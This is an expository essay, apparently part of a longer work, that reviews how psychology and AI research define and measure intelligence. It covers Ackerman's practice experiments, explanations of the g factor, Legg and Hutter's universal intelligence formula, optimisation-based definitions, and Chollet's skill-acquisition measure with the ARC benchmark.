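In 1904, psychologists already disagreed about how practice affects the correlation between intelligence and sensory tests. Spearman reported that a little practice made the correlation larger, though he allowed that extensive training might reverse the effect. He also noted that Alfred Binet had found the opposite, with correlations that appeared on the first trial and almost disappeared when the same people took the tests again.

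Ackerman's theory specifies when practice should weaken the correlation. It covers skills that involve movement, such as operating simple machinery, but not purely intellectual ones such as chess. He adopts the idea from earlier work that people learn a skill in three phases, and he links each phase to a different ability. At first, learners have to understand the task and try out strategies, so general ability matters most. Once they have a workable strategy, they improve by carrying it out faster and with fewer errors, and perceptual speed, a form of processing speed, matters more. In the last phase the skill is automatic, and differences in performance depend mainly on psychomotor ability, which is how quickly and accurately people can move when they already know what to do.

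The theory applies in full only to consistent tasks, in which the same signal always requires the same response. Typing is consistent because the letter Q is always in the same place. If someone rearranged the keyboard every minute, the typist would have to keep thinking, and general ability should continue to matter however long they practiced.

Ackerman published eight experiments on the theory in 1988. In one, 100 students saw two-letter codes on a screen, each standing for a key on the number pad. "MM" meant the middle key of the middle row, which is 5. The students took 13 ability tests and completed 810 trials over two sessions. Their average response time fell from 1,252 to 731 milliseconds. The correlation between general ability and performance was moderate at first and then declined, while the correlation with psychomotor ability rose.

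The last experiment used a more demanding task, simulated air traffic control. Sixty-five students brought planes down through a stack of holding positions and landed them on four runways before the planes ran out of fuel. Six rules governed the planes, and whether some types could use a short runway depended on the weather, which changed about twice a minute. Ackerman treated the task as mostly consistent because the rules never changed. Over three hours of practice, the average time to respond to a change in the wind fell from 16.2 to 5.1 seconds. Reasoning ability again correlated less with performance as practice went on, and psychomotor ability correlated more. In a further experiment, the 86 students mentioned above practised for four hours. General ability was most important at the start and then became less so, while perceptual speed became more important before its importance levelled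 off.

Practice also made people more alike. In the three-hour experiment, the standard deviation of the students' times, a measure of how widely they are spread, dropped by 77%, from 9.2 to 2.1 seconds. That drop exaggerates how much their efficiency converged, because all the times had become shorter. As a share of the average time, the spread fell from 57% to 41%, and on the key-pressing task it fell only from 19% to 16%. After practice, people still differed in efficiency, but general ability was a weaker predictor of who would be efficient.

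This broadly agrees with Sternberg's view that practice makes a task automatic and frees attention. It also gives the two-part account some support, because it suggests that performance on the same task depends on different abilities when the task is novel than when it is familiar.

### How well the results have held up

The support is weaker than Ackerman described. In a critical summary titled *Ackerman (1988)*, the psychologist David Hambrick (1998) reviewed the eight experiments and found the decline in the importance of general ability in six of them, the second to the seventh. The air traffic experiment was not one of the six because its decline was not statistically significant. That isn't surprising with 65 students, since detecting a change in a correlation takes a large sample. The predictions about perceptual speed had less support, as only three of the eight experiments had a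 significant trend, and those trends didn't clearly fit the theory.

Hambrick also questioned the role of consistency. In several experiments, students memorised the names of categories, such as "animal", and then looked for a word from one of those categories among other words. In the consistent version, a target word was always a target, while in the varied version it could be a distraction on the next trial. General ability mattered more at first in the varied version, and Ackerman concluded that its influence also lasted longer there. But to Hambrick, its influence seemed to decline at strikingly similar rates in both versions. If so, practice weakens the correlation between general ability and performance even when the task never becomes fully routine, which Ackerman's theory doesn't explain.

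Harder tasks have produced the opposite trend. In 1992, Ackerman tried a more realistic air traffic simulation in which people guided arrivals, departures and planes passing overhead. According to Hambrick's summary, *Ackerman (1992)* (1998), the correlation between general ability and overall performance stayed stable with practice, while the correlations with reasoning and spatial ability rose. The theory can explain the overall result, because the task mixed consistent and inconsistent parts. It has more trouble explaining why performance on the arrivals, which were supposed to be consistent, correlated increasingly with general ability. As the theory predicts, requests for information, which required little thought or movement, correlated less with every ability as people practised. *Ability determinants of complex skill acquisition* compared people who trained alone with people who trained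 in pairs, and found that cognitive ability became more important over the sessions in both groups.

Voelkle, Wittmann and Ackerman (2006) write in *Abilities and skill acquisition* that most researchers assume abilities and skill acquisition are related, but that studies have not found a consistently strong correlation between them.

A few hours in a laboratory is also very little practice compared with a career. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviews studies of people with years of experience. In data on about 16,000 American workers, the correlation between intelligence scores and supervisors' ratings declined somewhat with experience, but was still 0.20 among those with more than ten years in the job, or 0.29 after statistical corrections. Among 1,474 soldiers in four jobs, including cooks and tank crew, the correlation between intelligence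 scores and hands-on tests of performance stayed between 0.38 and 0.42 for the first five years.

Such figures don't refute Ackerman's theory, because most jobs keep presenting new problems. A cook with five years' experience, for example, still has to manage when a delivery doesn't arrive. The theory implies that the correlation should fall in routine jobs and persist in varied ones. Hambrick and colleagues describe a study that tested this, with mixed results. With experience, general ability became less important in simple jobs but slightly more important in jobs that require a high tolerance for repetition.

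Evidence from games is just as hard to interpret. A combined analysis of chess studies found that fluid ability correlated with skill at 0.33 among unranked players and 0.10 among ranked ones. But nearly all the unranked players were young people, nearly all the ranked ones were adults, and the studies measured the two groups' skill in different ways, so the lower correlation among ranked players may not reflect the decline Ackerman predicted.

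A study of 263 players of the board game Go is more informative about novelty. Fluid ability correlated at 0.27 with how well they chose moves in positions set by the researchers, but had almost no correlation with their rank. Hambrick and colleagues suggest that the set positions were new to the players, whereas in a real game a skilled player can steer towards familiar ones. If that is the reason, the players used fluid ability for unfamiliar positions and relied on practice for the rest, which roughly fits the two-part account. But this is an after-the-fact explanation, and the study did not vary how familiar the positions were.

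General ability (g) tends to predict performance best when a task is new. Its influence often shrinks as people practise simple, repetitive tasks, but may not shrink much for complex work. This makes g a better guide to invention on novel goals than to efficiency on familiar ones, though it doesn't measure invention alone.

### What might cause the correlations

Whether efficiency and invention are one thing or two also depends on why scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman favoured a common cause, which he compared in the 1920s to a mental energy that powers every kind of thinking. Later candidates include the speed of nerve signals and the capacity of working memory. If there is such a cause, efficiency and invention are partly two effects of the same thing, just as a strong heart helps with both sprinting and swimming. The two-part account could still be a good description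 of what intelligent agents do, but its two parts would not be separate abilities. Given Ackerman's results, a common cause would also have to matter less for some practised tasks.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a common cause. If the mind contains 100 small, independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them, any two tests will share about 25. If every process contributes equally, the tests will correlate at 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, and factor analysis will produce a strong general factor even though nothing in the mind is general. Kovacs and Conway have since developed a more specific version. In their theory, most mental tests use a limited set of processes for controlling attention and holding information in mind, and fluid reasoning tests rely on them most. A weakness in one of these processes can therefore hold a person back on many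 problems.

On this view, whether efficiency and invention are one thing depends on how many processes a particular pair of tasks share. This explanation fits the practice experiments quite well, because a task that has become automatic no longer needs much control of attention and so has less in common with a reasoning test. The same task could therefore move from invention to efficiency with practice.

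Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a third explanation, mutualism, in 2006. In this account of development, which underlies the comparison of IQ to the Dow Jones index, a child's abilities may start out unrelated but strengthen one another. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow arguments, and a child who can follow arguments learns more words from them. After some years, children who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Mutualism implies that efficiency and invention are separate abilities that become linked during human childhood. Practised skill would help with new problems, as in Sternberg's theory, and the methods people invent would become routine. An agent that developed differently could be efficient without being inventive, or inventive without being efficient.

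All three explanations can account for the same table of correlations, so the table isn't enough to choose between them. Evidence about how children develop might help. In the simplest version of mutualism, the correlations should be weak in very young children and become stronger with age, whereas a common cause present from birth could produce them at any age. Each explanation may also be partly right. A child could have a generally efficient brain, use the same working memory for many tasks, and learn to reason better by reading.

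Whatever its cause, g describes differences between people. If everyone became able to solve twice as many problems on every test, the correlations between tests would not change. A factor analysis would give the same loadings, and everyone would keep the same standing on g despite being far more capable. In a group of people with identical abilities, there would be no correlations to analyse and no g to find, yet they might still be very good at solving problems. A g score therefore compares a person with a group. It doesn't define intelligence in a single agent, which must reach familiar goals and invent ways to reach new ones whether or not there is anyone to compare it with.

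## What do formal definitions based on achieving goals measure?

A person's standing on g depends on who else took the tests. Legg and Hutter wanted to measure any agent without comparing it to others, because some machines outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology keeps changing what the average machine can do. They took the informal idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula piece by piece.

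### Building the formula

An environment repeatedly sends an agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent responds each time with an action. We can tell a person to win at chess, but a dog or a simple program wouldn't understand the instruction, so Legg and Hutter convey the goal as a dog trainer does, by rewarding some behaviour and not the rest.

In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent should notice after a while and change its guess.

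An agent's performance in an environment is its expected total reward, written V(π, μ), where π is the agent and μ the environment. Which agent scores higher can depend on when we stop counting rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a turn, while another explores for 80 turns at 0.2 a turn and then earns 1.0. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a stopping point by including only environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much an early reward is worth compared with a late one, and V lies between 0 and 1.

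Legg and Hutter then combine the environments, including every one that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so Legg and Hutter can't weight them all equally. They give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

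Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen reference computer. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K). An agent's universal intelligence, Υ (the Greek letter upsilon), is the weighted sum of its performance over all environments:

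Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

### Two agents in three environments

Nobody can compute the full sum, but a toy version with three environments shows how it works. The first environment shows a green light and gives a reward whenever the agent presses the left of two buttons. The second shows a red light and gives a reward whenever the agent presses a different button from last time. The third is chess, and the agent uses the same buttons to enter its moves in code. Suppose their complexities are 2, 3 and 6 bits, though real programs would be far longer.

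One agent, the specialist, plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random in the other two environments, where it gets half the available reward. The other, the learner, picks up simple patterns from experience but loses every game of chess.

| | Green light | Red light | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/64 | |
| **Specialist's V** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.203 |
| **Learner's V** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.325 |

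With equal weights, the specialist would score higher, averaging 0.67 against 0.57. The formula reverses the order because chess is complex and therefore gets little weight. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a very basic program that only records which actions have brought rewards, because that program can make some progress in almost any environment.

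An agent programmed to press left under a green light and to alternate under a red one would score higher than both. It would get every reward from the first press, for a total of 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, while the learner loses a few rewards finding out what to do. Under the two-part account, the learner's discovery would count as a modest invention, but in the formula it appears only as a delay in earning rewards. No term in the formula depends on whether a goal is new to the agent.

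Novelty does matter indirectly. The full set of environments includes countless ones that begin with a green light, and the agent has to learn from experience which one it is in. A programmer could not store answers for all of them, so an agent could score highly without learning only if it had an impossibly large table, like the one in Block's conversation machine. Legg and Hutter would call even that machine intelligent, because it could solve a huge range of problems.

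### Should computation count?

Universal intelligence measures one kind of efficiency, how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience, because an agent that learns slowly misses rewards. But the time, memory and energy an agent uses to think don't affect its score. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment consistent with its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

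Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence. They call resource limits in such a definition "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible agent has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they didn't need to economise. Legg and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human does. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is much smaller.

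The rat is a good example if the resource is brain tissue, but it's less convincing if the resource is time. If the rat solved the same problems as a human in a tenth of the time, many people would call the rat more intelligent.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, still treats intelligence and efficiency separately. It places universal AI at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence, and defines algorithmic efficiency as the amount of computation needed to reach a given level of performance. It cites estimates that the computation needed to train a system to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by a factor of about three each year.

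Other definitions factor in a resource the system uses. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) compares the number of independent outputs a system can produce with the length of its program and stored data. A lookup table scores close to zero because every new answer makes the table longer, while a short rule, such as carrying in addition, can produce any number of answers. But this measure leaves out the working memory a system uses while running, so it would not penalise a short program that needs a vast amount of it.

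### Can anyone calculate it?

No program can work out the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment, so nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition rather than a test, and compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no pattern that could be used to compress it, even though nobody can check for every pattern. If randomness meant passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

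This is a fair reply, but a definition that nobody can calculate is only useful if people can approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggest testing the agent in randomly generated environments and using a measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes the measure computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the original isn't suitable for evaluating real agents directly and offers an approximation. An older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, uses a computable measure of complexity to grade letter puzzles such as "a, d, g, j, ...", where the answer is "m". Researchers have given it to people with sensible results, but it only covers prediction and filling gaps, and the person taking it never has to act on an environment.

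The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem. Suppose we replace the one in the toy example with a computer that has the rules of chess built in, so that chess takes 1 bit to describe, the green light 3 and the red light 4. The specialist now scores 0.594 and the learner 0.163, so their ranking is reversed even though neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter admit that changing the computer can change the ranking. Their main defence is that switching computers can't change any complexity by more than the length of the program that lets one imitate the other, which should be small for reasonable computers. They expect the ranking of highly intelligent agents to change little. But a difference of just 10 bits in complexity changes a weight by a factor of 1,024, and Legg and Hutter write that nobody has yet found an elegant solution to the problem. *Is Complexity an Illusion?*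 (2024) cites a result by the AI researcher Jan Leike to argue that complexity is a matter of interpretation and may have no correlation with an agent's performance. It instead defines intelligence by how few examples an agent needs to generalise.

Chen notes that rewards are also hard to define precisely in practice, and that they become hard to test if we place them inside the agent, like an animal's pleasure.

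### Measuring optimisation in bits

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", where optimisation means steering events towards outcomes that the agent prefers. One reason he gives in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) is that a definition shouldn't use humans as the standard. He compares IQ to a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers. Another is that agents' preferences have no common scale. Multiplying all of an agent's satisfaction scores by five leaves its preferences unchanged, so we can't compare two agents by their average satisfaction.

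Yudkowsky therefore counts how rare such a good outcome is. We list all the possible outcomes, rank them by the agent's preferences, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The optimisation power in bits is the number of times we have to halve the full set to get down to that fraction:

optimisation power = log₂(1 ÷ fraction of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a courier's route has ten junctions with two turnings at each, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. A courier who finds the best one has reached the top 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits. If the search took 5 minutes, the efficiency is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 bits per minute.

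The Machine Intelligence Research Institute adopted this as a working definition in *What is Intelligence?* (2013). It divides by resources because, if two agents are equally able to get what they want but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently. This accounts for the efficiency that Legg and Hutter left out, but it gives no extra credit for novelty. A courier who finds the best route for the first time and one who has driven it for years both get 10 bits, and the second probably takes less time.

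The number of bits also depends on which outcomes we list. If we add 1,024 routes that go twice round the same roundabout, the best route becomes the top 1 in 2,048 and is worth 11 bits, though the courier has done nothing more. A rare outcome also isn't always difficult to achieve. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay compared two ways of writing a string of 10 million ones and zeros. In the first task, neighbouring digits must never differ. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a pleasant song when a computer plays them as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, even though the task is harder.

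Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy only because we immediately see a short program for it. An agent that could only try strings at random would find it harder than the song. That is true, but an agent that sees the short program is more intelligent than one that guesses, and we want a measure of intelligence to reflect that. Both agents would get the same number of bits for a correct string, so they could differ only in the resources they used.

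### Ratios and production functions

The economist Robin Hanson objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense". He proposed a production function, which describes how much a system produces from any combination of inputs. For a courier firm, it would give the number of parcels the firm delivers with any number of drivers and vans, and so how many more it would deliver with an extra van. For an agent, the inputs could include time and computing power, and intelligence would be one of the features that determine what the agent achieves with them.

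Hanson has a point, because a single ratio can mislead. Suppose one courier delivers 20 parcels in two hours and 60 in six, while another delivers 30 in two hours but gets tired and delivers only 45 in six. The second courier is more efficient over two hours (15 parcels an hour against 10), but the first is more efficient over six (10 against 7.5). A production function includes both results.

Yudkowsky conceded that dividing by resources was naive. If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, their ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. Blind guessing takes about a trillion attempts to reach the top 1 in 2⁴⁰, but about a trillion trillion to reach the top 1 in 2⁸⁰, so a mind that reaches the second target with only twice the work must be doing something cleverer than guessing.

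However, Yudkowsky doubted that production functions would solve the problem, because the extra output per extra unit of input is still a ratio. Information is also hard to add up, since a second copy of a file is worth almost nothing, and it isn't clear how much of a resource a writer uses when an essay draws on a thousand memories. Market prices could put everything on one scale, but then the result would depend on how wisely other people set the prices. He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

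Sunehag (2026) develops such an ordering in *From Grind to Grasp*. A system's "grasp" of a task is the performance it can reach with each possible amount of computation, with outside help held fixed. One system dominates another if it can reach every level of performance the other can, using no more work for each. Neither of the two couriers dominates the other, and the same can be true of two chess programs if one plays better with little computation and the other improves more with a lot. Sunehag calls success that takes a lot of work "grind".

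Sunehag also distinguishes the work of using an ability from the work of acquiring it. A chess endgame table, which stores the result of every position with only a few pieces left, takes a huge amount of computation to build and very little to consult. Familiar goals, too, often take much more work to learn than to achieve afterwards. The two-part account leaves open whether practice counts as a resource, that is, whether to include the work of acquiring an ability. François Chollet's measure of skill-acquisition efficiency is mostly about that work.

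### Too little knowledge and too few resources

Legg and Hutter quote Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. His definition covers both economy and novelty in one condition. An agent with insufficient resources can't examine every option, so it has to economise. An agent with insufficient knowledge will meet situations for which it has no ready method. For example, a courier who finds the bridge closed with twenty minutes left on the shift is short of both time and knowledge.

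Wang's definition is therefore close to the two-part account, and it explains why the two parts belong together. But it may be too strict about familiar goals. A courier on the usual route with a full tank and plenty of time lacks neither knowledge nor resources. The two-part account would still count the courier's efficiency as intelligence, but a strict reading of Wang's definition would not, because the courier has nothing to adapt to.

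Wang also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's formula, but it doesn't meet Wang's condition because it never runs short of computing resources. No such agent can exist, so this disagreement has little effect on how anyone would rank real ones. The larger practical difference is that Wang's definition, as it stands, has no formula and gives no scores.

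### Other ways of dividing intelligence

Some formal theories have two parts but divide intelligence in a different place. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats a goal as a series of smaller goals. Solving is reducing uncertainty at each step, such as choosing a single move in chess, and planning is choosing a good sequence of steps. In simplified form, the theory's general equation is:

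intelligence = solving × (α + β × planning)

Solving and planning each run from 0 to 1, and the weights α and β add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.8 for solving and 0.5 for planning gets 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.6. An agent that solves nothing gets 0 even if it plans perfectly, while one that solves everything without planning gets α. Hochberg acknowledges that the choice of weights is arbitrary, which is a difficulty for any definition with several parts.

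Solving and planning don't correspond to efficiency on familiar goals and invention on novel ones, because either kind of goal can require both. A courier plans a familiar round every morning, while moving the beehive to the houseboat might need one clever solution and hardly any planning. Efficiency is mainly part of planning, where the agent's route to the goal is compared with the best one.

Hochberg accounts for novelty separately, through difficulty, defined as the complexity of the goal divided by the agent's expected ability at goals of that kind. Expected ability falls as the goal gets further from what the agent knows. A goal with a complexity of 12 has a difficulty of 0.5 for an expert with an ability of 24 and 2 for a beginner with an ability of 6. Under this definition, a novel goal is just a harder goal, and reaching it needs no separate kind of ability. Hochberg warns that an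 agent's expected ability may be impossible to estimate, because each attempt at a goal makes similar goals less surprising.

Legg and Hutter's formula requires someone to specify the rewards. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) instead derives them from the environment, given a choice of resource such as program length, time or energy. A computer can calculate the result fairly quickly if the resource is the number of actions, but if it is program length, the computer would need an oracle, a hypothetical device that supplies answers no program could find.

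McCane also describes intelligence along two dimensions. Competence is how well an agent performs compared with the best possible performance, and learning efficiency is how quickly its competence improves with experience. This is closer to the two-part account than Hochberg's division is. Competence after practice resembles efficiency at familiar goals, at least if the chosen resource is the one we care about. Learning efficiency describes how quickly a novel goal becomes familiar, and it would distinguish the pianist who needed a week to master a piece from the one who needed a year. But it differs from invention, because an agent may learn quickly by copying a good teacher, and an inventor may take years to find a method nobody else would have found.

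### Are powerful rulers the most intelligent people?

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains confuses it with power. When he once gave this definition, someone asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepts that such leaders are competent and clever, but concludes that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. He argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make many people cooperate, rather than from exceptional reasoning. Intelligence doesn't reliably bring success either, as in the case of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty.

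The objection is stronger against Patel's informal definition than against Legg and Hutter's formula. The formula covers every environment a computer could simulate, and in nearly all of them, including the one with two buttons, a ruler such as Stalin would have no army or office to use.

The formula also averages out luck, which Legg and Hutter illustrate with a game. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Anyone who says yes gets the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time, without knowing that the questioner will shoot whoever says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player might miss the pattern, say no to the thirteenth, and survive. A single success, even a very large one, is therefore weak evidence of intelligence.

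Dividing achievement by resources partly fixes a definition that judges people by what they achieve in the actual world. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 workers move a million tonnes of earth for a canal, while a village engineer moves 200 tonnes with 10 workers in the same time. The ruler has achieved 5,000 times as much, but the engineer has moved 20 tonnes per worker and the ruler only 10. As with the gift from Bill Gates, the division removes the advantage of simply having more resources.

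The answer depends on whose resources we count. If we count only the ruler's own time, a one-minute order that results in a canal looks extremely efficient. If we count the workers and engineers, we should also include their thinking, and then the canal is evidence of the state's intelligence rather than the ruler's. Sunehag argues more generally that we have to fix the boundary of a system before comparing it with another. He allows the system to be a group, and counts the work of coordinating its members among the resources it uses.

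Dividing by resources also does little to separate intelligence from luck in how rulers gain power. Stalin was a cobbler's son who began with no army and no state, so his achievement was enormous relative to his starting resources. Part of that may well have been intelligence, since he was evidently skilled at political manoeuvring. But many people were competing for power in Russia, and the ratio can't show how much of his success was luck. We would need to know how he would have done in other circumstances, which is the kind of thing Legg and Hutter's formula is designed to measure, though nobody can run the test.

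One reader replied to Patel that an AI system could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, run as thousands of cooperating copies, and gain power that way. That may be right, but it's a claim about what intelligence could cause. If we defined intelligence as power, we couldn't ask whether more intelligence leads to more power.

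## How can efficiency on new tasks be scored?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet writes that developers can give a program any level of skill by supplying enough knowledge or data. They can write what they know about a game into the program before it plays, or let it practise on an unlimited supply of examples. The program's final skill therefore doesn't show how good it is at learning.

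Skill is good evidence of intelligence in people. A strong chess player had to learn the game, and could probably have learned many other things with the same ability. But a chess program's skill may come mostly from its programmers' work. Some researchers complain of an "AI effect", in which critics stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine masters it. Chollet thinks this complaint confuses the program with the intelligence of the people who built it. In his view, a single task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new ones.

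### Skill, difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet separates the system that learns from the "skill program" it produces for a particular task. For example, a training algorithm for video games is a learning system, and the trained network that plays one of those games is a skill program. During training, the system revises the program using feedback from a series of situations. The program is then tested on new situations without further help from the system, and its average result is its skill.

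The other three quantities in his formula refer to the solution, the shortest program that reaches the required skill. Its length in bits is its Kolmogorov complexity, the same measure Legg and Hutter use for environments.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system has before training starts. If the solution is 100 bits long and the system already contains 20 of those bits, its priors are 0.2. Knowledge that is irrelevant to the task hardly counts, so if a system that is learning draughts already contains a lot of medieval history, that barely lowers its score.

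Experience is the sum of the relevant new information the system receives at each training step, divided by the length of the solution. Suppose a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten lessons of a 100-lesson course. The other 90 contain nothing new for it, so they don't add to its experience. For a slow learner that needs all 100 lessons, all of them count.

Generalization difficulty measures how far a task's solution goes beyond what was sufficient in training. It is the share of the solution left unexplained by the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, together with whatever the system knew at the start. Chollet's wording describes it as the share that the training program explains, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which his argument depends on.

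He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that everything above zero is true, but this rule mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is also true. A program that stored both original points and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right, but in practice its extra length would have looked like a waste.

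Leaving out some weights, each task contributes:

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full formula averages this over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope:

I = Avg over T [ ω · θ · Σ Pr(C) · GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Here T is a task, θ is the skill level that counts as solving it, and ω is the value we place on solving it. C is one possible course of training, and Pr(C) is the probability that the system goes through it. GD, P and E are generalization difficulty, priors and experience. The sum includes only courses that end with the task solved, so a system that succeeds half the time gets roughly half the credit.

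### Three systems with the same skill

Suppose three systems end up playing a new game equally well. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that ω and θ are both 1 and that every system always succeeds.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast learner** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| **Slow learner** | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| **Pre-programmed player** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

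A test of skill alone would rank the fast learner, the slow learner and the pre-programmed player equally. The slow learner scores a third as much as the fast one because it needed the same information several times. This repetition is how its experience can exceed 1. The pre-programmed player has the same total of priors and experience as the fast learner, but its makers left it almost nothing to work out.

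Breadth also matters. If the fast learner can't learn a second game at all, its average over both games is 0.30, lower than that of a system that scores 0.40 on each.

### Efficiency at learning

Chollet combines the two parts of the two-part account by measuring how efficiently a system learns something new, meaning how much skill it gets out of the information it has. The pianist who mastered the piece in a week would score higher than the one who took a year, if they started with the same knowledge. The noughts and crosses program that looks up its moves, an awkward case for the two-part account, would score about zero because it had every answer from the start.

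Combining the two halves in one formula leaves out most of the efficiency on familiar goals. If two surgeons learned an operation from the same number of cases and perform it equally well, they get the same score, even if one of them now takes half as long and uses half as much blood. A task's scoring could include speed, but the formula doesn't require it. Chollet recognises other kinds of efficiency, including computation, time, energy and risk, and suggests that others could add them. Of these, the computation that a finished skill program uses would be closest to the two-part account's efficiency on familiar goals. He also writes that many definitions may be valid and that his is meant to be useful for research, so there is no contradiction in wanting both accounts.

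Nobody can calculate the formula exactly, because it uses Kolmogorov complexity. Even a rough estimate would be hard to make for a modern AI system. To measure its priors for a puzzle, we would have to know how much of the solution the model already contained after training on a large part of the internet. Chollet designed a test that tries to control priors and experience instead of measuring them.

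### Coloured grids

Chollet published the first version of the benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), alongside the formula in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to mirror the grid or to change every cell of one colour to another. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right.

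Each task has its own rule, and the official test set is secret. The tasks are supposed to need only what psychologists call core knowledge, which is the understanding of object persistence, goal-directed behavior, small numbers, and simple geometry that people have from birth or soon after. Everyone gets the same few examples. The score can then be the percentage of tasks solved, provided nobody has brought in extra knowledge.

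The winner of a public competition in 2020 scored about 20%, and the winner in 2024 scored 53.5%. OpenAI's model o3 reached 87.5% at the end of 2024. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, was released in March 2025, and its tasks use rules that take several steps. People needed about 300 seconds per task, compared with 30 on the original version, and the average person got 66% right, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*. The winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

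A system that learned a lot from a little can get the same percentage as one that already knew a lot. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small model from scratch on only ARC puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. If a large language model also scored 44%, the two would rank equally on the test, but Vakde's model would probably score higher under Chollet's formula because it started with much less knowledge. We can't be sure, because the training puzzles contain every concept in the evaluation puzzles, as Vakde notes, and this makes the generalization less difficult.

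### Did o3 just try everything?

The AI researchers Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud argue in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that o3's score on ARC was not a sign of intelligence. They point out that every ARC rule combines operations from a small, fixed set, such as rotating or recolouring, and that a system can check any candidate rule against the example pairs before it submits an answer. It can therefore try an enormous number of combinations and keep one that fits.

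If a rule applies five operations in order, each chosen from 50, there are 50⁵, or 312.5 million, possible rules, which is too many for a person to try but manageable for a computer. Most problems outside ARC don't allow trying every possibility. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine ruins the drink, and a driver can't learn to take a corner by crashing thousands of times. Simulation can help, but only if people already understand the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud add that the hardest part of many problems is deciding how to represent them, which ARC has already done for the solver.

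Their main evidence about o3 itself is its cost. The run that scored 87.5% used an estimated $346,000 of computing, or $3,460 a task. Chollet had attributed such costs to the system's search through a vast number of possible programs, though he also called the result a genuine breakthrough.

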